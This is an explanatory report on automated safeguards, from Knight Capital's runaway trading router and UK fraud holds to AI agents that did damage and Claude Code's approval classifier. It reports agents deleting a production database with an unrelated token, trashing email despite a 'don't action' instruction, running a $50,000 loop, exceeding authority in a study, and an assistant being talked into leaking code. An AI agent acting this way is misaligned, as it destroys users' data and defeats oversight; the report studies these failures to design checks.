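Once trading began, the eighth server kept sending orders no matter how many shares Knight had already bought or sold. The router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or nearly 1,500 trades a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want, and had sold about $3.15 billion of other shares it didn't own. It lost the $460 million on these positions.

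Senior employees noticed positions building up in an internal account as soon as the market opened. Staff seem to have spent most of the 45 minutes looking for the cause while the router stayed connected to the market. One attempted repair removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, which made the problem worse because those servers then started running Power Peg too.

Knight could have stopped the orders without understanding them, by disconnecting the router. The SEC criticised the firm for not telling its technicians when to do this. Disconnecting the router would also have interrupted genuine customer orders, and an employee with no instructions may hesitate to switch off a system that handles 1% of US share trading. If a firm decides in advance what level of losses or orders justifies a shutdown, its staff don't have to decide during the emergency.

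The half-life formula doesn't fit this case, because the harm grew for as long as the router ran. The loss averaged about $10 million a minute. At that rate, waiting five minutes for a manager to approve a shutdown would have added about $50 million to the loss.

### Checks before an order leaves

The SEC already had a rule against this kind of accident. In 2010 it adopted the market access rule, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), and brokers had to comply with most of it from July 2011. A broker's systems must reject orders that would take a customer or the broker itself over a preset credit or capital limit, orders whose price or size is out of range, and orders that look like duplicates. The broker sets the limits and ranges, must keep these financial checks under its own control, and must review them at least once a year.

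Software can apply all of these checks before an order goes out because none of them requires judging whether the trade is wise. The table compares the rule's main requirements with what the SEC found at Knight.

| Requirement | What Knight had |
|---|---|
| Reject orders that would exceed the firm's capital limit | Limits for some trading groups, but no firm-wide limit that could block orders |
| Reject orders with an unreasonable price or size | A price cap that didn't apply to the 212 orders |
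| Reject apparent duplicates | No adequate comparison of the orders leaving the router with those entering it |
| Review the controls regularly | Reviews that didn't consider a malfunction in the router |

A limit on the size of single orders would probably not have helped. Knight traded 397 million shares, averaging about 100 per trade, an ordinary size. Only the total was abnormal, so the useful checks were the ones that added up orders.

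Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions appeared, but the limit wasn't connected to the software that sent orders. At the morning's average pace, those positions would have passed $2 million in about a second. Knight's main monitoring tool displayed positions only after the trades had happened, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. It sent no alerts and didn't display the limits, so whoever was watching had to know them.

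The account held positions from several sources, so a hard stop at $2 million might have blocked legitimate trading. A much looser limit would still have prevented most of the loss. If Knight's software had cut off the router once unwanted positions reached $200 million, it would have done so after about 80 seconds at the average pace. At the same ratio of loss to positions, Knight would have lost about $14 million.

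Before the accident, Knight had assessed its controls and concluded that they met the rule. Its staff had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that each one worked, but they hadn't asked what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The firm knew how to build an automatic stop, because one of its trading groups had strategies that shut down when losses passed a limit.

Knight paid $12 million to settle the first case under the rule, according to the SEC (2013). That is less than 3% of what the accident cost, so the risk of an accident already gave brokers a far stronger reason than the penalty to set sensible limits. Some firms still set unreasonable limits or lack procedures to return a temporarily raised limit to its earlier value, according to the *Market Access Rule* from FINRA, the body that supervises American brokers. A limit that is far too high will never block a normal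 order, so a firm may not discover the problem until an accident.

### The five-second pause

Exchanges can also pause trading briefly when prices move too sharply. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes, an event known as the flash crash. Much of the early selling was in the E-mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 share index. One fund manager's program sold about 35,000 of these contracts in 13 minutes, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

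Many investors leave standing instructions to sell if the price falls to a certain level. These sales push the price down further and can trigger more of them. The exchange, CME, had software designed to interrupt this cascade, according to FIA's *CFTC and SEC Hold First Meeting of Joint Advisory Committee*. At 2:45:28 p.m. the software paused E-mini trading for five seconds, during which traders could enter, change or cancel orders.

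After the pause, buyers returned and the price began to recover, even though the fund manager's program went on selling until 2:51. CME Group (2010) credits the pause with starting the rally. The timing supports this, but this is only one event, and CME was describing its own system. The gap between buying and selling prices soon returned to normal, but the number of orders waiting in the market initially stayed much lower than before.

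The pause helped because people were ready to respond. They must already have been watching the market or have had software ready to trade, since nobody can investigate a crash in five seconds. An advisory committee to the regulators thought the pause had worked well but might be too short after major news, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*.

The pause in futures trading didn't stop trading in individual shares, some of which later sold at absurd prices. CNN Money's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reports that in June 2010 the SEC approved a five-minute halt in any stock whose price moved 10% within five minutes.

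This kind of halt would have stopped only part of Knight's accident. The SEC counted 37 stocks in which Knight did more than half of the trading and the price moved by over 10%, and some of those moves probably took longer than five minutes. In many of the other stocks, Knight could build up a ruinous position without moving the price enough to trigger a halt.

### How banks decide which payments to stop

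A bank has to find a few fraudulent payments among a very large number of honest ones. Its software scores each payment, usually in a fraction of a second, using details such as the amount, the recipient, the device and the customer's past behaviour. Most payments go straight through. The software blocks some of the most suspicious and escalates other doubtful ones to the customer or a member of staff.

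Banks can send very few payments to a human reviewer, because fraud is so rare. In 2021, one in 10,188 transfers over Faster Payments, the UK's near-instant transfer system, resulted in a scam, according to *Roundtable UKF paper on risk based approach to sending payments* by UK Finance, the trade body for British banks.

Suppose software flags 90% of scams and 1% of honest transfers. A million transfers would include about 98 scams, and the software would flag 88 of them along with about 10,000 honest transfers. Staff would have to contact more than a hundred honest customers for every scam they found. For half of the flags to be correct, the share of honest transfers flagged would have to fall from 1% to about 0.009%.

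In 2025, UK banks stopped £1.68 billion of unauthorised fraud, such as payments with stolen card details. This was 70p of every pound criminals tried to take, according to UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), so the banks missed 30% by value, or roughly £700 million. The true miss rate may be higher, because the banks report these figures themselves and could count the same money more than once when a thief retries a blocked payment.

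Criminals stole £1.28 billion in total that year, including through authorised push payment scams, in which they deceive customers into sending the money themselves. These scams are harder to detect because the real customer is using their own device and password. Asking the customer to confirm the payment may not help, since they believe the criminal's story. UK Finance says victims of romance scams make an average of 9.7 payments before they realise they are being deceived. Persuading such a customer, which bank staff call "breaking the spell", can take much longer than an instant payment allows.

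### Four business days to investigate

British banks used to have until the end of the next business day to make a payment or refuse it. Since 30 October 2024, HM Treasury's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024) have allowed them to hold a suspicious payment until the end of the fourth business day after they receive the order. By the end of the next business day, the bank must establish reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer. If a customer orders a payment on a Monday, the bank has until the end of Tuesday to find grounds for suspicion and until the end of Friday to decide whether to make the payment.

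The bank can use the time only to contact the customer or someone else who can help it decide. It normally has to tell the customer about the hold and the reasons for it by the end of the next business day. The rules cover sterling transfers within the UK that the payer starts, so they don't apply to ordinary card purchases. They also don't require a bank to hold any payment, according to *Authorised Push Payment Fraud* (2024) by the FCA, the regulator responsible for the rules.

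If a hold causes the customer to owe interest or charges, the bank must pay them, whether or not the payment goes through. Unlike a social media platform that wrongly removes a post, a bank bears at least some of the cost of its false alarms. The compensation is narrow, though, and wouldn't cover a customer who lost a house because the deposit arrived on Friday instead of Monday.

Nobody has published evidence on how well the holds work. A member of parliament asked how often banks had used them in 2025 and how much fraud the holds had interrupted. The minister replied in June 2026 that the Treasury doesn't collect this data, according to Parallel Parliament's *Payments* (2026). RPC's *Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024), from the government's regulatory watchdog, had already listed the plan for monitoring and evaluation among the parts of the impact assessment that could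 be stronger, though it approved the assessment.

The closest evidence concerns a different policy. From 7 October 2024, UK payment firms had to refund most victims of authorised scams. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) found that the monthly value of such scams over Faster Payments averaged about 21% less after that date than in 2023. The evaluation did not cover the new holds, but they began only three weeks after the refund rule, so the 21% would include any effect they had.

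One firm told Frontier Economics that it had introduced holds for higher-risk payments and that its losses were about half what it had forecast. But it had also brought in new machine-learning models, warning screens and checks on incoming money at about the same time, and its forecast may have been too pessimistic.

The 21% figure also excludes many scams that victims are slow to report. Frontier Economics counted the value of scams reported within six months, but victims may take 18 months on average to report an investment scam. UK Finance objects to the evaluation partly for this reason.

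Frontier Economics found that the holds and other new checks added friction to some high-risk payments, including transfers to cryptocurrency firms, but it found little sign of wider harm to customers. Use of Faster Payments kept growing.

### What instant payments leave to refunds

When transfers took days to clear, a bank that became suspicious overnight could often still stop one. An instant transfer arrives within seconds, and a criminal who receives it can move the money through a chain of other accounts before the victim suspects fraud. In the euro area, banks now have ten seconds to complete an instant payment. No person has time to review the payment unless the bank holds it before sending it.

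The software therefore limits what the staff can achieve. If it flags 60% of scams and the staff stop 80% of those, together they prevent 48%. Even if the staff had a month for each case and never made a mistake, they would prevent only 60%, because the payments for the other 40% would have left within seconds.

After that, the main remedy is a refund. Under the terms Frontier Economics describes for authorised scams, the victim's bank normally has five business days to pay, or up to 35 if it needs more information. The obligation covers up to £85,000 per claim, and the sending and receiving firms split the cost equally. Customers got back 65% of the value of their losses after the rules began, compared with 54% before. *Fraud victims get £243 million back*, from the PSR, the payments regulator behind the rules, gives the total by the end of 2025.

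Customers get a full refund in more than 98% of unauthorised fraud cases, according to UK Finance's *Over £600 million stolen by fraudsters in first half of 2025*.

A refund returns the customer's money without taking it from the criminal. Sending firms recovered only 16% of the value of the claims that qualified for refunds, so someone other than the victim bore the remaining 84%. Such a refund is compensation rather than the exact restoration that Waghmare and Sufi define, and it doesn't remove the distress of having been deceived.

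Refunds can still prevent later fraud by giving banks a reason to improve their checks. The firms with the highest fraud rates before the policy had the largest falls afterwards, which Frontier Economics takes as a sign that the new costs changed their behaviour. Some of that improvement might have happened anyway, since firms with an unusually bad year tend to do better the next. But several firms said in interviews that they had invested in prevention because they would now have to pay for refunds.

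### When an AI agent does the buying

An AI agent with access to a customer's account can make a purchase the customer didn't want, even when no criminal is involved. In Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), Aashis Luitel gives the example of an agent that orders a shirt after a user asked it to find one for less than $30 but not to buy it.

The retailer recorded an order from the user's account, the payment service recorded the charge, and the company that provides the agent recorded the instruction not to buy. All three records can be accurate. The purchase went through because some weeks earlier the user had given the agent permission to shop, and that permission was still valid. The retailer could check the permission but couldn't see the new instruction.

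Knight's $2 million limit failed in a similar way. It was set in one system, but the software that sent the orders never checked it.

A spending mandate is a digitally signed statement of what an agent may buy. It is meant to pass the user's limits on to the other companies involved, and the signature lets a retailer or payment service detect any later change. Google launched its Agent Payments Protocol, which uses mandates, in September 2025. If the user is present, they approve the exact basket and price. If they are away, the agent can buy something that meets conditions they approved in advance, such as a maximum price.

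These records help settle disputes because they can show what information each participant received. They prevent a bad purchase only if someone compares the purchase with the mandate before the money moves and refuses it if the two don't match. A retailer that also accepts the older kind of permission would still sell the shirt to an agent that had no mandate.

Luitel argues for a check before each action as well as a record that nobody can secretly alter. In his design, the agent's provider turns the request into limits that other systems can enforce. For the shirt, the limits might allow 15 minutes of searching but forbid buying anything or passing spending power to another agent. The user approves the limits before the agent starts. This approval matters because software could misread the request as permission to spend $30, and every later check would then approve the order. Users will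 catch such mistakes only if they read the limits they approve.

Congress is considering the AI AGENT Act, which Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026. The bill deals mostly with records and would generally require agents that act for a user to record their actions in real time. It would also direct NIST, the US standards agency, to identify or develop ways to verify that a user had authorized an agent. Luitel notes that the bill doesn't expressly require evidence linking the user's request to the retailer's and payment service's records. Even a complete real-time record can't stop a payment unless it is connected to a system that can refuse one.

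The market access rule suggests that a system for checking agents' payments should look at total spending and duplicate orders as well as the size of each purchase. A limit on single purchases wouldn't stop a fault that repeats small ones, just as a size check wouldn't have stopped Knight's 100-share trades. Suppose an agent may spend up to $50 at a time and a fault makes it place a $40 order every minute. It would spend $2,400 in an hour without breaking its limit. A total limit of $200 a day would stop it after five orders, and a check for duplicates might stop it after one.

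An order can meet every numerical limit and still be wrong, as when an agent buys a $28 shirt in the wrong size. To catch that mistake, the user or another AI model has to judge whether the order matches what the user meant, much as AI classifiers now check some coding agents' commands. For a cheap shirt, the simplest solution is probably to let the purchase through and rely on the shop's returns policy. Asking for the user's approval makes more sense for a non-refundable flight.

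JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and Morgan Stanley were taking steps to contain AI agents, according to an Axios report cited in TechRadar's *AI agents are going rogue inside bank accounts*, an opinion piece from October 2026. The banks had found agents in customers' accounts that seemed to be doing more than the customers had asked. According to the TechRadar piece, no wave of agents emptying savings accounts has been confirmed, so the restrictions seem to be mainly a precaution.

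Agents also make fraud harder to detect. The *Annual Fraud Report 2026* describes software that looks for unusual behaviour even when someone logs in with the right password. An agent acting honestly for a customer may type, click and shop differently from that customer, and so set off false alarms. If the bank trains its software to ignore those differences, a criminal's agent becomes harder to spot. Requiring agents to identify themselves would help the bank recognise the honest ones.

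British rules on holds and refunds don't fit an agent's honest mistake very well. A bank can use the four-day hold only if it suspects fraud or dishonesty, so it can't hold a payment just because an agent misunderstood its instructions. The refund rules for authorised scams apply only if someone deceived the consumer. If a fake shop deceives the agent while the consumer is asleep, the bank could hold the payment on suspicion of fraud, but it is less clear that the consumer would qualify for a refund.

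A customer might argue instead that a purchase against their instructions was unauthorised, which would bring much stronger protection. The bank could reply that the customer had given the agent access to the account. Bramwell (2026), in *Can You Get Your Money Back*, calls the legal protections for agents' financial mistakes "murky". Until courts or regulators settle who pays, banks have less reason to build checks for these mistakes than for scams, where they already know they will bear much of the loss.

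## AI agents that did damage before anyone could stop them

Some damage done by an AI agent, such as deleting a database, can't be made up for with a refund the way an unwanted purchase can. In three incidents from 2026, none involving an attacker, an agent destroyed data, trashed email or ran up charges before anyone managed to stop it.

The first incident was an AI agent's deletion of PocketOS's database in April. The company's founder, Jer Crane, published his account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the next day. The second incident happened in February to Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, who had asked an open-source agent called OpenClaw to suggest which emails she could delete. Willison (2026) reproduces a screenshot of the agent's commands and her attempts to stop it. *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Google's security firm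 Mandiant, describes the third incident. An unnamed financial company was using an agent to resolve discrepancies in its accounts, and the agent got stuck in an expensive loop.

| Stage | PocketOS | Yue's inbox | Accounting agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission given | Routine work in a test environment | Suggest deletions, then wait for approval | Read and change billing databases |
| First harmful act | A deletion request on the afternoon of Friday 24 April | Trashing mail without approval | Repeating paid calls after a tool failed |
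| Harm complete | 9 seconds later | Yue interrupted it | Less than an hour later |
| Person notices | Within 10 minutes | During the deletions, at about 6 p.m. | After more than 15,000 calls |
| Agent stopped | It had already finished | When Yue killed its processes | After about $50,000 in charges |
| Damage repaired | Old backup by Saturday evening, the rest within six days | Trashed mail probably recoverable | Charges already incurred |

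### One request at PocketOS

The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes, when it found a login credential that didn't match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, or virtual disk, at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway.

The agent needed an API token, a kind of password for software, to delete the volume, and it found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but Railway's tokens worked for any purpose, including deleting volumes. The volume turned out to hold the live database. It also held the backups, because Railway stored a volume's backups inside the volume.

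Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, but PocketOS would have lost the same data if he had done so within one. Someone watching the agent's screen would have had nine seconds to understand the command, and interrupting the agent wouldn't have cancelled a request that Railway had already received. A reviewer could have helped only earlier, while the agent was looking for a token unrelated to its task.

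A faster repair would have helped a great deal, though. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars and the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day reconstructing bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. He restored a backup, but it was three months old. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the rest. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reported on 30 April that Crane and Railway both said the data was back.

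The agent did have written rules against destructive actions. When Crane asked it for an explanation, it quoted a rule never to run "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asked for them. Git is a program for tracking versions of code, so the rule didn't literally cover deleting a disk at a hosting company. The agent also wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. This explanation, which Crane calls a confession, is weak evidence of what went wrong because the model composed it afterwards in reply to his question. Railway's software could have blocked the request, which a written rule can't do.

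Railway already had a safeguard against this kind of mistake. When a customer deleted a volume in Railway's dashboard, the company kept the data for 48 hours, according to a Railway blog post quoted by Tom's Hardware. Requests sent by software, which can delete far more than a person in the same time, skipped that delay. Another customer had already lost a database that way on 13 April, according to the support thread *Postgress volume lost*.

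### A stop message that didn't work

Yue had used the same workflow on a test inbox for weeks without trouble, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. When she connected her real inbox, she asked the agent to suggest what to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to" (SmarterArticles, *AI Agents Overstep One in Five*, 2026).

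The real inbox was much larger than the test inbox. When an agent has collected more text than its model can process at once, its software condenses the earlier text to make room, which is called context compaction. Yue said compaction lost her instruction, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026). The small test inbox would probably never have triggered compaction, so weeks of successful tests were little evidence about this risk.

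One command in the screenshot was meant to "trash EVERYTHING in inbox older than Feb 15" except messages on a keep list. Yue used her phone to tell the agent to stop, but it carried on. She ran to her Mac mini, which hosted the agent, and later told the agent that it hadn't stopped until she "killed all the processes on the host", according to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*.

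A stop message is only more input to the model, which may fail to follow it or receive it late. Killing the process stops the agent whatever the model does. Crane describes a case in Cursor from December 2025 in which a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", and the agent acknowledged the instruction and then ran more commands. A member of Cursor's team publicly acknowledged a critical bug.

Yue noticed the problem while it was happening, so most of the avoidable delay was in stopping the agent. At a hypothetical rate of two messages a second, the agent would have trashed 120 messages during a one-minute run to the computer. A working stop button on her phone would have saved most of them, but it would have helped less if a single command had trashed the mail in bulk.

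Yue's inbox also lacked an enforced check before each deletion. If the software had let the agent read mail and list suggestions but not move messages, losing the instruction would have done no harm. The commands in the screenshot sent mail to the trash, where Gmail normally keeps it for 30 days, so she could probably get most of it back.

Yue later asked the agent whether it remembered being told to wait for her approval. It replied, "Yes, I remember, and I violated it." Her question had just repeated the instruction, so the reply doesn't rule out the explanation that compaction had removed the instruction from the model's context before it started deleting.

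### The $50,000 loop

*One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) retells Mandiant's case of an accounting agent that came across a corrupted null value, a marker for a missing database entry. The tool it used to format the record failed, but the agent kept trying to correct the record, and each attempt set off more paid calls to other software. In less than an hour, it made over 15,000 calls and ran up about $50,000 in charges. It also disrupted live transactions, because it could write directly to the company's billing databases.

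That is more than $3 a call and over four calls a second. The losses grew for as long as the software ran, as they did at Knight Capital, so a faster human response would have reduced them. If the loop lasted an hour at a steady pace, stopping it after ten minutes would have saved about $42,000.

Cloud billing alerts lag roughly a day behind actual spending, according to InfoQ (2026), so a person who reacted instantly to one would have acted about 23 hours after the loop ended. A budget doesn't necessarily stop the spending either. Tom's Hardware's *Google Cloud customer wakes up to $18,000+ bill despite $7 budget* describes a consultant whose bill ran up overnight after an attacker found a forgotten key. This was theft rather than a runaway agent, but a budget that only sends warnings can't stop either one.

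The accounting agent needed a spending ceiling, like the daily limit that would stop a faulty shopping agent. At the average price and pace, a $500 ceiling would have stopped the loop after about 150 calls, or 36 seconds. The price of a call to an AI model depends partly on the length of the answer, so the software has to reserve the highest possible price before each call to keep several simultaneous calls from exceeding the ceiling.

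A ceiling would have protected the company's transactions less, since even 150 attempted corrections could damage a live database. Churchill argues that the agent should have stopped and asked for help as soon as the formatting tool failed. He also thinks it should only have been able to propose corrections, which a person or a second check would then apply.

### How often agents exceed their authority

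These cases became public because something went wrong and someone chose to describe it, so they can't show how often agents cause damage. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the data-security company Cyera, counts 188 cases in which agents did damage without an attacker. That would be one case in about 5,300 tasks if agents carried out a million tasks over the same period, or one in about 5.3 million if they carried out a billion. The count also leaves out failures that companies didn't disclose.

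A simple count of incidents would also give the incident with Yue's inbox the same weight as the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Reporting may improve, because in October 2026 three US agencies published ten practices for dealing with rogue agents, including ways to report incidents (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*). The practices are voluntary, however, and even complete reporting wouldn't show how many tasks went well.

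An experiment can measure how often agents exceed their instructions, though only on the tasks it tests. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Northeastern University with Carnegie Mellon, started from 44 documented cases in which an agent had done so. For each case, the researchers recorded what the user asked for, what would count as finishing the task, and which actions the user had not authorised. In one case, a user asks an agent to diagnose a programming error and consult an online forum. The agent may read the forum but not post there from the user's account.

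The researchers turned the 44 cases into 286 tasks, mostly by varying the setting, the stakes or the pressure on the agent. They ran every task once with each combination of four models, two levels of reasoning effort and three agent software frameworks, for a total of 6,864 runs. The test environment didn't block the unauthorised actions, but it always left a permitted way to finish the task. A simulated user answered the agent's questions and otherwise stayed silent. Another AI model then judged each run. On a sample of 100 runs, it agreed with a human checker 97% of the time about whether the agent had exceeded its authority.

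Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol in its best configuration to 26.6% for GLM 5.3 in its worst. Raising reasoning effort barely changed the overall rate, and configurations that finished more tasks were no better at staying within their limits. By the study's figures, about 12% of all runs included an unauthorised action of a kind the researchers classed as directly harmful to safety or privacy.

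In matched pairs of tasks, agents exceeded their authority more often under ordinary pressures (23.5% of runs) than when someone had planted malicious instructions (17.6%). A filter that detects only attacks would therefore miss many of these cases.

Agents that consulted the user before finishing exceeded their authority in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for agents that didn't. Asking may have prevented some unauthorised actions, but agents may also have asked more often on tasks where the limits were easier to see. The simulated user refused every unauthorised action the agent proposed, while a real person might be busy or approve a request without reading it.

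The 19.2% is not a rate for everyday use. Zhang and colleagues based the tasks on situations where agents had already gone wrong, which probably raises the figure. They also counted only the unauthorised actions they had listed in advance, which lowers it. The timing is more informative than the rate. Each run was limited to five minutes, so a reviewer who looked an hour later would have found every unauthorised action already finished.

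### Making time for a review

If reviewers can't keep up with an agent, software can delay when the agent's actions become final. Delayed deletion marks data as deleted and schedules its removal for later. Someone can cancel the deletion until the data is removed.

The 48-hour wait that Railway added after the PocketOS incident works this way, and Railway emails the customer a link to restore the volume. Crane's ten minutes were too slow to stop a nine-second deletion, but would have taken less than half a percent of the 48 hours. PocketOS might still have gone offline briefly, because its software could have lost access to the database as soon as the agent sent the request.

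Railway also delayed the deletion of backups, which used to disappear along with their volume, according to a summary of its post on daily.dev. Even so, 48 hours can be too short, because a window that opens on Friday afternoon closes on Sunday afternoon, before many companies return to work. PocketOS noticed at once because it needed its database constantly, but a company that lost an old archive might not notice for months.

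Delaying deletion also causes problems. In the support thread *Volume stuck in deletion grace period blocking new deployments*, a Railway customer couldn't reinstall a service because the deleted volume still counted towards their storage limit. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, another customer, meirelon, saw a volume still listed after deleting it, assumed the deletion had failed and kept repeating it. An agent could make the same mistake and look for another way to remove the data. A command that skips the wait would help both customers, but it would also remove the protection against agents unless it required credentials they can't access.

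An agent that stages its changes prepares them as a draft, and nothing happens until someone applies them. A person can first review the changes together and notice, for example, that a cleanup of the staging environment includes the live database. Railway's own agent now stages destructive operations, according to daily.dev.

If nobody reviews them, a delayed deletion goes ahead, while a staged one never takes effect. Delay suits routine deletions that are usually right, and staging suits rare changes that could do serious damage. Staging has the same weakness as approval prompts, because it depends on someone reading the changes. Crane wants a confirmation step that an agent can't complete by itself. One of his suggestions, typing the volume's name, wouldn't achieve this, because an agent can type the name. A code sent to someone's phone would, provided the agent can't read that person's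 messages.

Separate backups give people even more time. If PocketOS had kept a daily copy somewhere else, it would have lost at most a day of bookings instead of having to use three-month-old data. The copy needs separate credentials as well as a separate disk, or an agent with a powerful enough token could delete it along with the original. Railway recovered the data from off-site disaster backups, according to the aggregator Particle News. If so, a separate copy existed, but PocketOS couldn't restore it without Railway's help.

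Whether a deleted volume can be recovered depends partly on the provider's defaults. Snowflake's *Snowpark Container Services job service* describes a change under which Snowflake saves a snapshot of a volume before deleting it. Akamai's *Delete a volume* includes a warning that deletion can't be undone. A customer who moves an agent from one provider to another could therefore make a reversible command irreversible without changing the agent.

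Companies need to keep backups for longer than it takes to discover a mistake. Suppose an agent writes a wrong figure into a company's accounts, and the company keeps each backup for 30 days. If someone notices the error on day 31, every remaining backup contains it. An undo function that reverses only the agent's change would keep the legitimate entries made since, but it becomes harder to use once other entries depend on the wrong figure.

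### What can't be undone

These methods work only while the data stays in systems the company controls, so they can't take back a delivered email. Gmail's "Undo Send" works only because Gmail waits up to 30 seconds before sending the message. A company could hold an agent's outgoing mail for an hour in the same way, but its replies would be slower.

Leaked data is even harder to recover. *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Mandiant's testers persuaded a company's internal AI assistant that it was taking part in an authorised security test. The assistant then copied confidential code to the testers' account on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The company's controls allowed the transfer because GitHub was an approved destination. If a real attacker had owned the account, deleting the files there wouldn't have removed any copies already made.

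A company can make a leaked password useless by quickly replacing it, but it has no similar remedy for a customer's leaked medical history. Even reading a file can be irreversible. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tasks, an agent only had to find a quarterly target in its workspace, but it searched elsewhere on the computer and opened a private finance file. Restoring a backup couldn't undo this, because the agent had read the file without changing it.

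## Approval before action in coding agents

Restoring a backup can't undo a file leak or unsend an email, so such actions have to be checked before they run. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is a good case for studying these checks because during 2026 it went from asking a person to approve each action to letting a second AI model decide, and Anthropic published error rates for both.

### Why people stop reading the prompts

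According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Claude Code at first asked for approval before every file write and shell command, and waited until the user answered. A shell command is a typed instruction to the computer, for example to delete a folder or install a program.

Users approved 93% of these prompts by the count in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a design post from March 2026. The figure had reached 97% in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published in August. A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If 98% of commands are harmless, a perfect reviewer approves 98% of them. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting a task, so they do push back when they have something worth reading. (Many of those rejected plans were presumably unsatisfactory rather than dangerous.)

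Other users got rid of the prompts. By June 2026, nearly half of Claude Code's command-line users had written rules approving some shell commands in advance, often so broadly that almost any program could run. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off.

Approval fatigue is the tendency to approve requests without reading them after answering many similar ones. Turan compares two guards for the same coding agent, one that sends its reviewer five requests and one that sends hundreds. The second reviewer has formally checked far more actions but is more likely to approve the one malicious command among them.

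The prompts also give people little to judge by. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents working on people's files and found that user review contributed to the problem in 105. In 80 of those 105, the user had let the agent's actions through automatically, and in 31, the prompt showed the command but not what it would do to the files.

Concern about the risks doesn't seem to make developers review agents' actions more closely. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed about 200 developers and found that more than 60% were very or extremely concerned about unsafe commands and leaked secrets. Yet among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers whose systems could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported doing this more often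 than the others for six of the seven types of action. These are self-reports, but they suggest that developers are focusing their attention in the wrong place, since they can still correct bad code before releasing it, whereas an approved command takes effect immediately.

### How long requests wait for a reviewer

Human approval also holds up the work. Suppose one person reviews requests from many agents. The reviewer can clear μ requests an hour, and λ requests arrive each hour. The average time from a request's arrival to the decision, in hours, is

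1/(μ − λ)

If a request spends an average of W hours in the system, λW others arrive during that time, so a new request finds λW ahead of it on average. Each takes 1/μ hours to review, as does the new request, so W = (λW + 1)/μ. Solving for W gives the formula.

For a reviewer who can clear 60 requests an hour, or one a minute, the averages are:

| Requests an hour | Average time to a decision |
|---|---|
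| 30 | 2 minutes |
| 50 | 6 minutes |
| 58 | 30 minutes |
| 59 | 1 hour |
| 60 or more | Keeps growing |

At 50 requests an hour, the reviewer is idle a sixth of the time, but a request still takes six minutes on average from submission to decision. This is because requests arrive in bunches, and the reviewer can't save idle time from quiet periods for busy ones.

The formula assumes that requests arrive at random but at a steady average rate, a single reviewer takes them in order, and none is withdrawn. It also assumes that review times vary widely, with many short reviews and a few long ones. If every review took exactly one minute, the average at 50 requests an hour would fall to three and a half minutes, and at 58 to about 15. Above 60, the queue would still keep growing. The long averages take days to build up, so a reviewer who starts each morning with an empty queue won't reach them.

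The formula is less accurate for a developer who supervises only their own agents, because an agent waiting for an answer sends no further requests. If each agent works for four minutes between requests and each request takes a minute to review, one person can keep up with about five agents. With ten agents, the queue never exceeds ten requests, but each agent works for only four of every ten minutes and waits for the other six.

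A reviewer who is falling behind can easily catch up by reading less. At 58 requests an hour, spending 30 seconds on each instead of 60 doubles μ to 120 an hour and cuts the average time to a decision from half an hour to less than a minute. Everyone notices the shorter queue immediately, but the weaker review stays hidden until a dangerous command gets through.

The safer way to shorten the queue is to reduce λ by sending people fewer requests.

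### How auto mode decides

Auto mode does this by giving most decisions to a classifier, a second AI model that approves or blocks the agent's actions before they run. Anthropic introduced it in March 2026 and made it the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August. By late November it was the default for terminal and code-editor sessions on every plan. The documentation from Anthropic gives the order in which Claude Code considers an action:

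1. It applies the user's own rules, which can allow an action, forbid it or require a prompt. Auto mode suspends rules so broad that they would let almost any program run.
2. It approves most file reading, and edits to files in the project folder other than certain protected ones. Programmers usually keep earlier versions of project files, so they can review these edits afterwards.
3. It sends nearly everything else to the classifier, mainly shell commands and network requests.
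4. If the classifier blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for another way to do the task.

The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and most of the actions the agent has taken. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to win approval. It also doesn't receive the contents of files or web pages, which could contain instructions planted by an attacker. A separate check looks for such instructions and warns the agent about them.

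Anthropic tried giving the classifier the explanations and file contents as well, and it became worse at catching overeager actions, which serve the user's goal but go beyond what the user authorised. Withholding even the user's messages produced the fewest misses, but the classifier then blocked things that users had plainly asked for. A drawback of the design is that if an agent tries to cancel a particular job, the classifier may be unable to tell whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up.

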